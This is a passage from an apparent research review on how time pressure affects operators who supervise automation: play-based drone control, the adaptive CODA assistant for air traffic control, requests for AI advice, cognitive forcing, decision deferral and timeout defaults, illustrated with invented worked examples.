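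The pairs worked in three ways. In one, they flew the drones and pointed the cameras by hand. In another, they also had camera tools, such as one that kept two cameras on the same spot. In the third, they could call plays to watch a place, patrol a route or prepare an attack. Without plays, the operator had to ready the laser and the missile in a menu, aim and fire. The attack play locked the cameras on the target and readied both weapons, so the operator only had to switch on the laser and fire.

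| | By hand | Camera tools | Plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score, as a share of the maximum | 61.6% | 47.5% | 66.2% |
| Civilian vehicles marked | 58.3% | 59.6% | 66.2% |
| Armed vehicles attacked correctly | 56.2% | 32.3% | 60.4% |
| Seconds to attack in the city | 64.5 | 32.2 | 33.1 |
| Chat messages answered | 64.4% | 54.4% | 54.8% |

Fern and colleagues conclude that plays gave the best performance overall, but the difference in overall score between plays and manual control was not statistically significant. With only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Plays most clearly helped people mark more civilian vehicles and attack in about half the time in the city. Attack times on the road did not differ significantly.

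Operators rated their workload about the same with plays as with the other two methods, roughly at the middle of the scale. They answered fewer chat messages with plays than by hand. Their instructions ranked chat last, so they may have spent the time they saved watching for vehicles.

Extra controls can hurt performance even when operators find them useful. Participants scored much worse with the camera tools than without them, but rated them 6.75 out of 7 for usefulness, the same as the plays, so a designer who asked operators which options they wanted would have kept the tools as well as the plays.

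Pairs scored higher overall with five drones (61.7%) than with three (55.2%), whichever way they controlled them. Unlike in RoboFlag, each extra drone added a camera but no enemy, and two people shared the work.

### When no play fits

Sometimes no play exists for a situation, or the available ones fit badly. Researchers call this a non-optimal play environment. They worry that operators used to good plays will become complacent, lose practice at manual control, or follow a poor play because the system offers it.

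The planning software in Miller's prototype reports a plan that the aircraft cannot carry out, such as one that needs more fuel than they have. But a feasible plan can still be wrong. If a boat is in distress two miles offshore, a coastal search will run without any error message while every vehicle searches the wrong place. The operator has to notice this, because the software checks only for the problems its designers specified.

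A hypothetical example shows why it matters so much that operators notice unsuitable plays quickly. Suppose directing four vehicles by hand takes 80 seconds and calling a play takes 10. When the play is unsuitable, the operator takes another 15 seconds to notice and cancel it, then directs the vehicles by hand, for a total of 105 seconds. If one play in five is unsuitable, the average time with plays is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 105 = 29 seconds, much less than the 80 seconds needed by hand.

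If the vehicles must be on their way within 100 seconds, an operator working by hand always meets the deadline, while one who calls plays misses it one time in five. To be on time after a bad play, the operator would have to notice and cancel it within 10 seconds. Plays can therefore save a lot of time on average and still cause more missed deadlines. The operator can avoid this by recognising an unsuitable situation before calling the play, which again depends on knowing the automation's limits.

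The RoboFlag results offer some indirect evidence that people go back to manual control. Players did better with both plays and manual control than with only one of them, which would make sense if they called plays when these suited the game and took over when they didn't. But a higher success rate doesn't show how soon they switched. In the drone experiment, one participant wrote that plays were best for setting up surveillance and that linking the cameras was better during an attack, so at least one user learned where each method worked.

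Both experiments tested people soon after training. The drone pilots practiced flying by hand for about an hour before the main trials and used manual control in some of them. Operators who call plays for months and rarely fly by hand could be much slower to take over, for the reasons Bainbridge gave in 1983.

### Who should choose when work piles up?

Even a play that fits takes some work to call, and operators need plays most when they have the least time to call them. *Dynamic Task Allocation for Human-robot Teams* treats this work as a reason for adaptive automation, in which the system reallocates tasks itself.

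Freedy, Weltman and colleagues (2007), in *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload*, prefer to let operators assign tasks when they choose, because automation that changes without their approval can be unpredictable. But they list unbalanced workload and slow switching between tasks as possible problems with delegation interfaces. Their design for controlling ground robots combines operator delegation with automatic changes. The operator decides how much to delegate, the system selects which information to display, and mission events can turn automation on or off. The paper describes the design and plans for testing it, but reports no results.

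Adaptive automation with several vehicles has some experimental support. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* reports that this automation improved performance in simulated reconnaissance missions, balanced operators' workload and helped them understand the situation better.

An air traffic control project has worked out in more detail when a system should step in. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, describe CODA, a digital assistant that takes over routine tasks from controllers. The team refined it in three workshops with experienced controllers in Toulouse. It has three modes, which differ mainly in what happens if the controller does nothing:

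| Mode | What CODA does | If the controller does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Monitors and informs | Tasks stay where they are |
| Proactive-Light | Proposes to take a task | The controller keeps the task |
| Proactive-Strong | Announces that it is taking a task | CODA takes the task after a short delay |

In Manual mode, the controller can still assign tasks to CODA, so the design is partly adaptable. The other modes are adaptive because the system determines when tasks are delegated.

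To select a mode, CODA rates traffic, the controller's task load and, where possible, the controller's mental state. Each gets a rating of low (1), medium (2) or high (3), both for the present and for the near future. The score for each factor is a weighted average,

*S* = *w*꜀ × current rating + *w*ₚ × predicted rating,

where the weights add up to 1. CODA uses the highest of the scores and changes mode when it has stayed past a threshold for a minimum time.

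Suppose, with invented settings, that the weights are equal and that CODA switches from Manual to Proactive-Light at a score of 2.5 and back at 1.5. Medium traffic that is about to become high scores 2.5, so CODA starts proposing tasks. If traffic then settles at medium, the score drops to 2 and the mode stays the same. CODA returns to Manual only when the score falls to 1.5 or below, for example when traffic is medium and about to become low. Without the gap between the two thresholds, small changes in traffic could switch the mode back and forth, and the controller would have to keep track of the current mode.

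Rating three factors on three levels, for both the present and the future, gives 3⁶ = 729 possible situations. To keep the rules understandable, Veyrié and colleagues also reduced these to a decision tree of depth four. Each branch supplies a short reason that CODA can display, such as that traffic will soon be high. The team checked the rules against 215 judgements from project partners, students and expert controllers about whether automation should increase, decrease or stay the same in a given situation.

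CODA's designers also decided in advance which tasks it may never take over. It can help change an aircraft's speed to smooth traffic flow, but not to keep two aircraft apart. If a flight might conflict with another, all its tasks stay with the controller. Because of these limits, the controller doesn't have to work out in a busy moment which tasks are safe to delegate, but CODA also offers no help with the hardest part of the job.

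CODA needs a reliable estimate of the controller's mental state to move to Proactive-Strong. The estimate may come from signals such as heart activity or eye movements. If it is missing or uncertain, CODA goes no further than proposing tasks, and in some settings it stays in Manual. This protects the controller's authority, but a faulty sensor during a traffic peak could make the controller approve each task again when they have the least time to do it.

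In Proactive-Strong mode, CODA goes ahead unless the controller objects, which saves little time if the controller still checks every task. Suppose ten tasks come up during a peak, and reading and approving each proposal takes 4 seconds, or 40 seconds in all. Checking ten announcements without having to approve them might still take 30 seconds, so most of the possible saving comes from not checking. Skipping the checks is more acceptable for a routine change of radio identification code than for a change of course, which is a good reason to restrict this mode to minor tasks. Veyrié and colleagues designed CODA to reduce workload, but their study collected controllers' opinions and did not measure workload or response times.

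Operators can also make some choices before the workload peaks. Miller's policies let the supervisor set priorities in advance, and an operator who expects a busy period can call a play while things are still quiet. An adaptive system that uses predicted traffic, as CODA does, can send its proposals while the controller still has time to read them. If the predicted traffic never arrives, the controller has dealt with a few unnecessary proposals during a quiet period.

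## Does asking for more information improve decisions made in a hurry?

An operator who keeps a decision instead of delegating it can still ask for more information before answering. On the vehicle screen, the request button might show raw evidence, such as the weather along each route, which the operator can compare with the aid's scores. It might also show the recommendation itself, if the screen hides Plan A until the operator asks for it, or an explanation of how the aid chose Plan A.

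Different kinds of information can push the operator in opposite directions. Suppose the aid has overlooked rain on vehicle 1's route and so recommends the wrong vehicle. A weather map lets the operator see the mistake and reject the advice, while the recommendation alone gives them a reason to send a vehicle they might not have chosen themselves. An explanation could do either. A chart with no rain symbol reveals the mistake to an operator who looks for the symbol, but a sentence wrongly saying that vehicle 1 will arrive sooner could convince them to send it. A high rate of requests for information could therefore mean that operators are checking the aid or that they are relying on it.

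### Asking for the answer

Asking for a recommendation improves accuracy only if the aid is more likely to be right than the person asking. *Is it auto or manual?*, a conference abstract, describes a simple test of whether people ask on that basis. Participants watched a cloud of moving dots, some of which drifted together, and judged the direction of the drift. Working alone, people are right about 95% of the time on the easy trials and 55% on the hard ones. The researchers told participants that an algorithm's recommendations would be right 70% of the time.

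If half the trials are easy, a person who always works alone is right 75% of the time, one who always follows the algorithm is right 70% of the time, and one who asks only on the hard trials and follows the answer is right 82.5% of the time.

In the first experiment, people chose whether to ask an algorithm for help, and some of them had a more accurate one that was right 80% of the time. It was still less accurate than people on the easy trials, so it gave them no new reason to ask on those trials, but they asked more often anyway.

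In the second experiment, the recommendation appeared automatically after 1.8 or 2.8 seconds, so people had to wait to see it. When the wait was shorter, they looked at the recommendation more often and also disagreed with it more often. Their response times suggested at least two groups. Some people agreed quickly, as if they thought the recommendation was more likely to be right than their own guess. Others took longer, apparently trying to combine it with what they could see. A deadline would probably hurt the second group more, since the first group needs almost no time to agree.

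Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied requests to an AI chatbot with and without a time limit. Participants answered seven questions designed to have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o on every question. Hidden instructions made the model randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. People with access consulted it on a little over half of the questions. When they did, they adopted its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong. People without access got 45.8% of the questions right, while those with access got 71.0% right when the model's answer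 was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong.

Access to the AI also raised people's self-rated confidence to 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people working alone, although about half of the AI's answers were wrong.

In the second experiment, 228 people had 30 seconds per question, with late answers counted as wrong, and another 257 had no time limit. Everyone had the AI on six questions and worked alone on one. "Frequent users" in the table are the people who consulted the AI at least twice.

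| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Consulted the AI when they could | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed its answer when it was right | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed its answer when it was wrong | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Accuracy without the AI | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Accuracy with the AI available | 51.9% | 38.9% |
| Accuracy of frequent users when the AI was right | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| Accuracy of frequent users when the AI was wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% |

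People in a hurry consulted the AI no more often than people with unlimited time. Asking may have become both more valuable and harder to fit in, because a hurried person is more likely to be wrong alone, but typing a question and reading the reply uses up a good part of the 30-second limit. People with the limit also followed right answers less often, possibly because some ran out of time to enter an answer after reading the AI's, though the paper doesn't break this down. The limit didn't significantly change how well people told right advice from wrong.

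This result is in tension with *Offloading Score* (2026), which describes the evidence that time pressure increases reliance on external tools as robust. To validate a new measure of reliance, the paper tests whether it is higher for people given one hour to build a web application than for people given four. This test assumes that time pressure increases reliance, so it can't also count as evidence that it does. Several of the studies the paper cites, including those on face matching and pathology, gave only mixed support for this effect.

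Having the AI available raised average accuracy by about five points without the time limit and six with it, even though the AI's answers were wrong about half the time. Shaw and Nave conclude that a correct AI protects people from some of the harm of time pressure. When the AI was right, the limit reduced accuracy by 8.7 points among frequent users and by 17.5 points among people who consulted it once or never. But people chose how often to consult the AI, and those who consulted it more also trusted it more and enjoyed hard thinking less. In an analysis that pooled all three experiments, the limit reduced accuracy by 13.5 points both when people had an AI that was right and when they had no AI, so any protection depends on people consulting the AI.

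The table also allows an estimate of how accurate the AI must be to be worth consulting. If it is right a share *r* of the time, frequent users with no time limit would answer 20.4 + 59.6*r* percent of questions correctly. This exceeds the 46.9% that people managed alone when *r* is above about 44%. With the 30-second limit, the threshold falls to about 35% because people do worse alone when hurried. The estimate is crude, since the unaided scores come from all participants and frequent users might have scored lower than that alone.

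The pooled analysis also looked at cases where people consulted the AI and it was wrong. With the 30-second limit, people rejected its answer and found the right one in 6.2% of these cases, about 12 percentage points less than without the limit. They rejected its answer and were still wrong in 13.8%, about 8 points more. So roughly three-quarters of the people who rejected a wrong answer found the right one without the limit, compared with less than a third with it. The exact figures need some caution, because they imply that people under the limit adopted 80% of the AI's wrong answers, while the second experiment's figure is 72.3%.

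On our vehicle screen, rejecting wrong advice is enough, because it leaves only one other vehicle to choose. An operator who has to come up with an answer, such as a new heading for a ship, could correctly distrust the aid and still run out of time to find a better one.

People can learn to reject more of an AI's wrong answers. In the third experiment, 238 people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and found out immediately whether they had been right. They overrode the AI's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for people without the payments and feedback, and they followed its right answers slightly more often. This experiment had no time limit, and it didn't test payments and feedback separately, so their individual effects are unknown. An operator who finds out a week later whether a search found anyone would have much less to learn from.

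### Checking the evidence

Asking for raw evidence should be safer than asking for an answer, because the evidence isn't biased towards the aid's answer. But it helps only if the operator looks at enough of it and understands it. Safety researchers often advise operators to consult several sources before accepting an imperfect aid's advice, but Kneeland and Houpt point to earlier research suggesting that people may rely on the aid alone even when other sources are available.

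Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, measured how thoroughly people checked an automated aid's diagnoses. Their 24 participants supervised a simulated industrial process while the aid diagnosed faults and recommended what to do. Before acting, participants could look up the system's readings to verify the diagnosis. The researchers compared the readings each person looked up with those a proper check required. People generally checked too little, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis were among those who had checked least. Training that exposed people to a few of the aid's failures made them check more, though still not enough.

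Operators can check all the relevant information and still follow a wrong recommendation. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that some people followed a wrong diagnosis because they hadn't looked at all the relevant readings, but others had looked up the contradictory reading and either discounted it or failed to take it in. A log of the readings people opened would make the second group look careful. The experiments tested training and types of aid, not deadlines, but a hurried operator is surely more likely to glance at a reading without absorbing it.

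A hurried operator can also check the wrong things. The vehicle screen has six scores to verify, three for each vehicle. If one of the six is wrong and the operator has time to check two at random, they will find the mistake one time in three. But if time counts for 80% of the mission, a mistake in a fuel score will rarely change which vehicle is better. An operator who checks the two time scores first will catch most of the mistakes that matter. An interface could help by showing the evidence for the heaviest score first.

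Operators also find it hard to keep checking because they usually find nothing wrong. If an aid is wrong on one mission in 20, an operator who checks ten missions has a 60% chance of finding no mistakes. All ten checks then seem like a waste of time to the operator, which is probably part of why showing people a few failures in training helps.

### Reading the reasons

The effects of explanations are harder to predict than those of raw evidence, because the operator can either check an explanation or just take it as a sign that the aid is competent. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, tested explanations in two US Army experiments. Participants supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles, and a software agent called RoboLeader suggested alternative routes when the current one looked dangerous. Different groups saw different amounts of the agent's reasoning.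 The researchers treated accepting a wrong suggestion as a sign of complacency.

In the first experiment, participants had information about their current route but not about the suggested one. Seeing the agent's reasoning made them less complacent. But further information that left the situation ambiguous made them more complacent again, worsened their performance and left their trust less well matched to the agent's reliability. In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and seeing the reasoning had little effect, while individual differences mattered more.

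These results may mean that reasons help operators who have nothing else to check a suggestion against. Once operators could see possible dangers on both routes, they could judge the suggestion directly, and the agent's reasons added little. The failure of the ambiguous information is more worrying, because an operator who asks for information when unsure, and gets something that doesn't settle the question, may fall back on the recommendation. The experiments varied what participants knew, not how long they had to decide. With a short deadline, an ambiguous explanation would leave operators even less time to do anything except accept the recommendation.

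People also differ in how they use explanations. In *Passing the Buck to AI* (Mei, Pang and colleagues, 2025), 810 people sorted statements about food into facts and myths and could look at an AI's suggestions. The researchers related their behaviour to decision-making patterns identified by psychologists. People inclined to buckpassing, or leaving decisions to others, were more likely to seek the AI's suggestions and rely on them, but spent less time reading its explanations. People inclined to vigilance, or gathering information thoroughly before deciding, spent longer on the explanations.

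Operators who often ask for more information may be less likely to check it. A manager who sees an operator request information on nearly every mission might take this for diligence, when the operator wants somebody else to decide. The time between opening an explanation and answering would be a better sign of diligence. These findings are correlations between tendencies and behaviour, and a deadline could weaken them by forcing vigilant people to read as little as everyone else.

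Explanations can improve accuracy when people use them. Chen and Luo (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, compared several kinds of support for decisions about managing diabetes. People's decisions were more accurate when they were shown the AI's confidence, a written explanation or a visualization of the AI's performance. The AI's confidence takes far less time to read than a written explanation, so a designer choosing one of these for a 12-second screen would have good reason to try it first.

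### When people stop looking

Operators often make several requests in a row, opening one chart and then another, until they have to stop and answer. Quan and Chin (2026), in *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, describe how the best time to stop depends on how the usefulness of new information changes during the search. If each piece is a little less useful than the one before, people can stop when the next one no longer seems worth the effort. If usefulness dips and then recovers, they need to watch the longer trend to avoid stopping at the dip. If it varies at random, the best guide is how much effort the search takes.

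For example, suppose each chart on the vehicle screen takes 3 seconds to read, and that the charts appear in order of usefulness. With the invented prices from earlier, a wrong vehicle costs 100 points and each second costs half a point:

| Charts read | Seconds | Chance of being right | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70% | 30 |
| 1 | 3 | 82% | 19.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 89% | 14 |
| 3 | 9 | 93% | 11.5 |
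| 4 | 12 | 95% | 11 |
| 5 | 15 | 96% | 11.5 |

An operator with no deadline should stop after four charts, because a fifth would improve accuracy by 1 point but carry a 1.5-point penalty. If the operator has a 12-second deadline and needs 2 seconds to click an answer, they have time for only three charts, and the expected loss rises by only half a point.

The deadline does much more harm if the charts appear in the opposite order, with the most useful one last. After three charts the operator is only 77% likely to be right, for a loss of 27.5. Without a deadline, the operator would read all five and lose 11.5, the same as in the better order. An operator who decides whether to continue based on how much the previous chart helped might stop before the third, because the first chart's 1-point gain in accuracy lowers the loss by 1 while reading it adds 1.5.

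A deadline makes operators stop gathering information sooner, and how much this matters depends mostly on what they have seen by then. One way to handle this is to leave out readings that aren't worth the time it takes to read them, as Horvitz and Barry's display for Mission Control did.

Even without a deadline, people don't always stop gathering information at the right point. Quan and Chin cite earlier findings that people whose attention is divided often stop early and give too little weight to rare events. Three charts from one operator's shift will usually show no rare events, such as sensor failures, so someone who stops there acts as if they never happen.

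Quan and Chin built an assistant to help people manage this kind of search. In two experiments with 54 people each, participants chose between two options by uncovering pieces of information one at a time. Depending on the setting, the usefulness of new pieces fell steadily, dipped before reaching its highest point, or followed no pattern. Participants could write notes and ask the assistant, which ran on a small OpenAI model, to summarize them. Some got the gist, and others got a more literal summary that kept the details. After each summary, the assistant asked participants what mattered most to them now or what they still needed to know.

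People decided more accurately and more confidently with the assistant than without it, especially when they couldn't predict how useful the next piece of information would be. Gist summaries were associated with more efficient use of information and seemed to reduce oversampling (searching longer than was worthwhile), though the paper reports the reduction only as a pattern in the data. Literal summaries led people to explore more, so gist summaries would suit a busy operator better.

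The experiments varied the type of feedback, not the amount of time. Writing notes, reading a summary and answering a question could easily take longer than our operator's whole 12 seconds, so a summary could help only if the operator didn't have to write notes first. The assistant also only condensed what participants had written down, so its summary would leave out the rain if they had missed it.

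### Making people think before they accept

If operators who request information often fail to use it, a designer could make it harder to accept advice without thinking. Medicine and aviation have long used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose, and researchers call such measures cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI recognized the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

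Some designs showed people the AI's suggestions and explanation immediately, in some cases with a warning when the AI was unsure. In the three forcing designs, people either clicked a button if they wanted to see the advice, answered before seeing the advice and could then change their answer, or waited 30 seconds for the advice while a message said the AI was processing the image. The analysis covers 199 people, each of whom used two of the designs.

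| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Identified the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's ingredient when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient and best replacement, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Forcing people to think made them follow fewer wrong suggestions, but it didn't make them more accurate overall. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the table implies that people also accepted right advice a little less often. When the AI was right, they identified the right ingredient on about 67% of meals, compared with 72% when the advice appeared at once. These rough figures show why the overall score hardly changed. People who worked alone still did much better than either group when the AI was wrong.

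Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs. A button that people could press whenever they liked did about as well as a compulsory 30-second wait, though the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. This is encouraging for information requests, because the button takes almost no time. At half a point per second, our operator would lose 15 points during a 30-second wait, the same as they would lose on average by delegating the mission to an aid that is right 85% of the time. On a 12-second screen, the advice would arrive long after the vehicles should have left.

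The designs that reduced over-reliance most were also the least liked. People who trusted the AI more and preferred using it did worse when it was wrong, while people who found the task harder were more likely to spot the wrong ingredient. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which applies cognitive forcing to AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can increase mental load, reduce performance and lower trust. An operator with other missions waiting would have good reason to look for a way around such disruption.

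The benefits also went mainly to people who enjoy demanding thought, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs raised the share of completely right answers from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait, but only from 3% to 6% among people low in it, which was not a significant change. Both groups got much better at spotting the wrong ingredient. Forcing therefore seems to have made everyone more suspicious of the AI, but only some people went on to find the best answer. Hurried people in Shaw and Nave's experiments also rejected wrong answers without finding right ones.

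None of these comparisons had a reported deadline. The closest test under time pressure is the alien medicine game of Swaroop and colleagues, where answering first reduced over-reliance but took longer. Answering first might be worth the extra time when the operator can spare it and the main danger is the aid's mistakes. Of the three forcing designs, only the button that hides the advice until the operator asks for it adds almost no delay of its own, which matters when the operator has 12 seconds in all. But it also lets a tired or rushed operator ask at once every time and accept whatever appears.

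## Does a way out of the choice help when time is short?

An operator who still has no answer after asking for more information may be able to defer the choice by leaving it for later or passing it to someone else. Deferral spares them a bad guess, but it takes time, moves responsibility onto another person, and can become a habit.

Whether deferring helps depends a lot on how early the operator does it. Under the same invented penalties, sending the wrong vehicle loses 100 points and each second of delay loses half a point. If a supervisor needs 40 seconds for a mission and is right 95% of the time, passing the mission on at once loses 25 points on average, 5 to errors and 20 to delay. That is better than answering immediately with 70% accuracy, which loses 30. But an operator who studies the mission for 12 seconds before passing it on loses 31, which is worse than guessing at the start.

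The supervisor can also run out of time. Ten operators who each see five missions a minute handle 50 a minute in total. If they pass 3% of these to the supervisor, three missions arrive every two minutes. At 40 seconds each, those take up all of the supervisor's time. At 6%, the queue keeps growing.

These figures apply only if the mission can wait. If a vehicle has to leave within 12 seconds, pressing "not now" only triggers the timeout default a little early. Much of the research on deferral concerns choices that can wait, such as purchases, so it applies more directly to the supervisor button than to the last few seconds of a countdown.

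### Choosing neither

In *The effect of time pressure on consumer choice deferral*, Dhar and Nowlis (1999) gave people under time pressure the option of choosing nothing. Across five studies, time pressure made people less likely to put off the decision when the choice was difficult, but not when it was easy.

In their explanation, people first select the better option and then decide whether to take it. With plenty of time, they weigh strengths against weaknesses, so when the options are close, they are unsure which is better and reluctant to take either. Under time pressure, they switch to a noncompensatory rule, in which a good score on one feature can't make up for a bad score on another. On the vehicle screen, such a rule might be "send whichever arrives sooner". An operator using it can easily select a vehicle even when the full scores are close, and so no longer has that reason to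 hold back. When one option is clearly better, selecting it is already easy, so a simpler rule changes little.

Hurried people also gave less weight to features the options shared when they decided whether to choose at all. That could be dangerous for an operator. If both vehicles would have to fly through a storm, the storm is the best reason to send neither, even though it doesn't help anyone choose between them. A hurried operator might well notice that vehicle 1 is faster and forget that both routes are bad.

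The studies involved shopping decisions under mild pressure, where someone who chooses neither product can usually come back tomorrow. Shoppers' preferences also have no right answer, so the results can't show whether the people who stopped deferring chose well. On the vehicle screen, fewer deferrals would be an improvement if the operators who chose were mostly right, but a problem if they were guessing.

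There is also some doubt that conflict between options makes people defer decisions more often. Tversky and Shafir (1992) argued in *Choice under Conflict* that it does, for example when one option is cheaper and the other is better. In *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral*, Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson (2023) reviewed the published data and ran 40 new replications with 26,703 participants. Their results cast doubt on whether the earlier findings replicate. If close choices don't reliably make people defer, the drop in deferral that Dhar and Nowlis found under time pressure may not be reliable either. It would therefore be unwise to design a screen that relies on a deadline to stop operators from deferring close calls.

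### Important decisions

The importance of a decision seems to affect deferral more reliably than conflict does. *Decision importance as a cue for deferral* (Krijnen, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans, 2015) reports seven experiments with about 2,600 Americans recruited online. The experiments varied how much depended on a described choice and asked whether people would decide now or later.

| Imagined choice | Deferred when less important | Deferred when more important |
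|---|---|---|
| Retirement plan affecting 3% or 80% of retirement income | 69% | 87% |
| The same, but free to switch or quit at any time | 65% | 79% |
| Laptop that the buyer can or can't return | 21% | 33% |
| Training course with a small or large effect on a career | 13% | 25% |
| Apartment for two months or two years, one clearly better than the other | 40% | 46% |

Waiting often had little benefit. In the second scenario, people could enrol and still change their minds, so deferring only meant saving less in the meantime. In the training scenario, they already had all the information they would get, and some would lose a $20 discount by waiting. People still deferred the important choice more often. Krijnen and colleagues conclude that people treat importance itself as a sign that a decision deserves more time. The exception was the last row, where one apartment was both cheaper and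 better located, and the difference between 40% and 46% was not significant.

Two of the other experiments are evidence against the idea that conflict causes deferral. When people had only one apartment they could rent, about 68% put off the decision. When they could also choose a second apartment with a better location and a higher rent, the share fell to 47% in one experiment and 55% in the other.

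An operator who followed the same habit would wait longest on the missions where delay does the most harm. But all of these choices were imaginary and none had a deadline, so we don't know whether people still wait longer on important choices under time pressure. Letting operators call a vehicle back might reduce unnecessary deferral, since people put off the laptop purchase less when they could undo it.

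### Giving up after a while

Bhatia and Mullett (2016), in *The dynamics of deferred decision*, propose a mathematical model of why people defer. Like the model that Mahoney and Houpt fitted to judgements of bar length, theirs assumes that evidence for each option builds up until one option reaches a boundary. It adds a personal time limit, and the person defers if no option has reached the boundary by then.

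This one addition reproduces eight earlier findings about deferral. For example, people defer less when one option is better in every respect, because the evidence for it builds up quickly. Bhatia and Mullett also tested the model in an experiment in which people chose with and without the option to defer. The choices were between films, according to Suzanne (2016) on a University of Nottingham blog, and people deferred more often whenever the model predicted a slow build-up of evidence. Penn Today's *People More Likely to Defer Making Decisions the Longer They Wait* reports that, on average, people who had not chosen after 3.5 seconds probably wouldn't choose at all. Bhatia says in the article that this figure would change with the setting and the importance of the choice, since buying a car, for example, takes longer.

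As a simplified example of how a deadline might work in this model, suppose an operator needs 60 units of evidence to answer. They gather 10 units a second on a clear mission and answer after 6 seconds, but only 4 a second on a close one, which would take 15 seconds. With a personal limit of 10 seconds, they answer the clear mission and defer the close one.

Suppose a deadline makes the operator cut their personal limit to 5 seconds. If they still insist on 60 units, they defer both missions. If they settle for 20 units, they answer the clear mission in 2 seconds and the close one in 5, and defer neither. Time pressure can therefore raise or lower deferral, depending on whether people shorten their time limit faster than they lower their standards. Dhar and Nowlis's shoppers seem to have lowered their standards, or at least simplified the question. An operator who lowers their standards too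 far will stop using the way out on the close missions it was meant for.

### When the clock runs out

Some people fail to answer in time without having decided to defer. In *Indecision under time pressure arises from suboptimal switching behaviour*, participants tried to select a target against a tight deadline, either by reacting to a signal or by guessing. They won less often than they would have by guessing every time, because so many attempts ended with no choice at all. According to the title, the cause was poor switching, presumably from waiting for the signal to guessing while there was still time.

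An operator who keeps looking for the rain until the twelfth second makes the same mistake. A "pass to supervisor" button wouldn't help them much, because they don't yet know they need it, but a warning a few seconds before the deadline might.

When time runs out, the interface applies its timeout default, the option set to take effect if the operator does nothing. Psychologists have studied defaults mainly as a way to steer people towards a choice, such as joining a pension scheme. White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, tested whether a default has more influence when people have less time. Participants earned an extra 10 cents and could give it to a charity. The screen had either "donate" or "don't donate" selected in advance. Some participants had 2 seconds to change the selection, and others had as long as they liked.

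| Share who donated | 2 seconds, "donate" preset | 2 seconds, "don't" preset | No limit, "donate" preset | No limit, "don't" preset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2 (119 people, imagined donation) | 73% | 31% | 50% | 57% |
| Experiment 3 (222 people) | 86% | 32% | 74% | 57% |
| Experiment 4 (637 people) | 86% | about 30% | 66% | 64% |
| All studies pooled | 78% | 33% | 61% | 51% |

In the pooled data, the preset option changed the donation rate by 45 percentage points when people had 2 seconds to decide, compared with 10 points when they had no time limit. The difference was consistent, and it appeared in a preregistered experiment with a nationally representative sample.

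The 2-second figures may be weaker evidence of persuasion than they seem. In the third experiment, people with the short limit took 2.0 seconds on average with hardly any variation, so many were probably still on the page when time ran out. The default then applied to them whether they wanted it or not, so a donation under the short limit isn't good evidence that the person agreed to donate. A mission log has the same problem if it records a plan as accepted by the operator when the plan went ahead after 12 seconds of silence.

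The default influenced people less when they knew about the time limit. In the fourth experiment, it changed donations by 46 points when people knew they had 2 seconds, and by 65 points when the page moved on without warning. A visible countdown might therefore make operators less likely to accept the default, although the default still had a large effect on people who were warned.

Giving away 10 cents is very different from supervising a vehicle, and it is unclear how far the result extends beyond a couple of seconds. White and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found no effect of decision time on defaults, but people in those studies took between 20 seconds and 5 minutes. Two of their own pilot studies with a longer time limit also found no significant default effect. Twelve seconds is much longer than two, but checking a plan also takes much longer than deciding about 10 cents,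 so the effect probably depends on whether people have enough time for the task.

### Acting unless vetoed

If operators do leave defaults in place more often as time runs short, more of the automation's plans will go ahead unchecked under management by exception, and more missions will stall under management by consent. Which is worse depends on how good the automation is on the missions where the operator doesn't respond.

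Suppose the operator answers 70 of 100 missions and runs out of time on the other 30, and the aid is right on 85% of those 30. Under management by exception, where the system acts unless vetoed, it sends the wrong vehicle on an average of 4.5 missions and loses 100 points for each, or 450 in total. Under management by consent, it sends no vehicle on any of the 30. The two arrangements do equally badly if a mission without a vehicle loses 15 points. If it loses more, for example because a missing swimmer is waiting, management by exception is better.

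But operators are more likely to run out of time on difficult missions, which may be difficult for the aid as well. If the aid is right on only 55% of the 30 missions where the operator doesn't respond, the system sends the wrong vehicle on 13.5 of them, and the break-even point rises from 15 points to 45. Someone who chose the default based on the aid's overall accuracy would then think the default safer than it is. It would be better to use the aid's accuracy on past missions that timed out, which designers can calculate if the log records timeouts separately from approvals.

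### Taking options away

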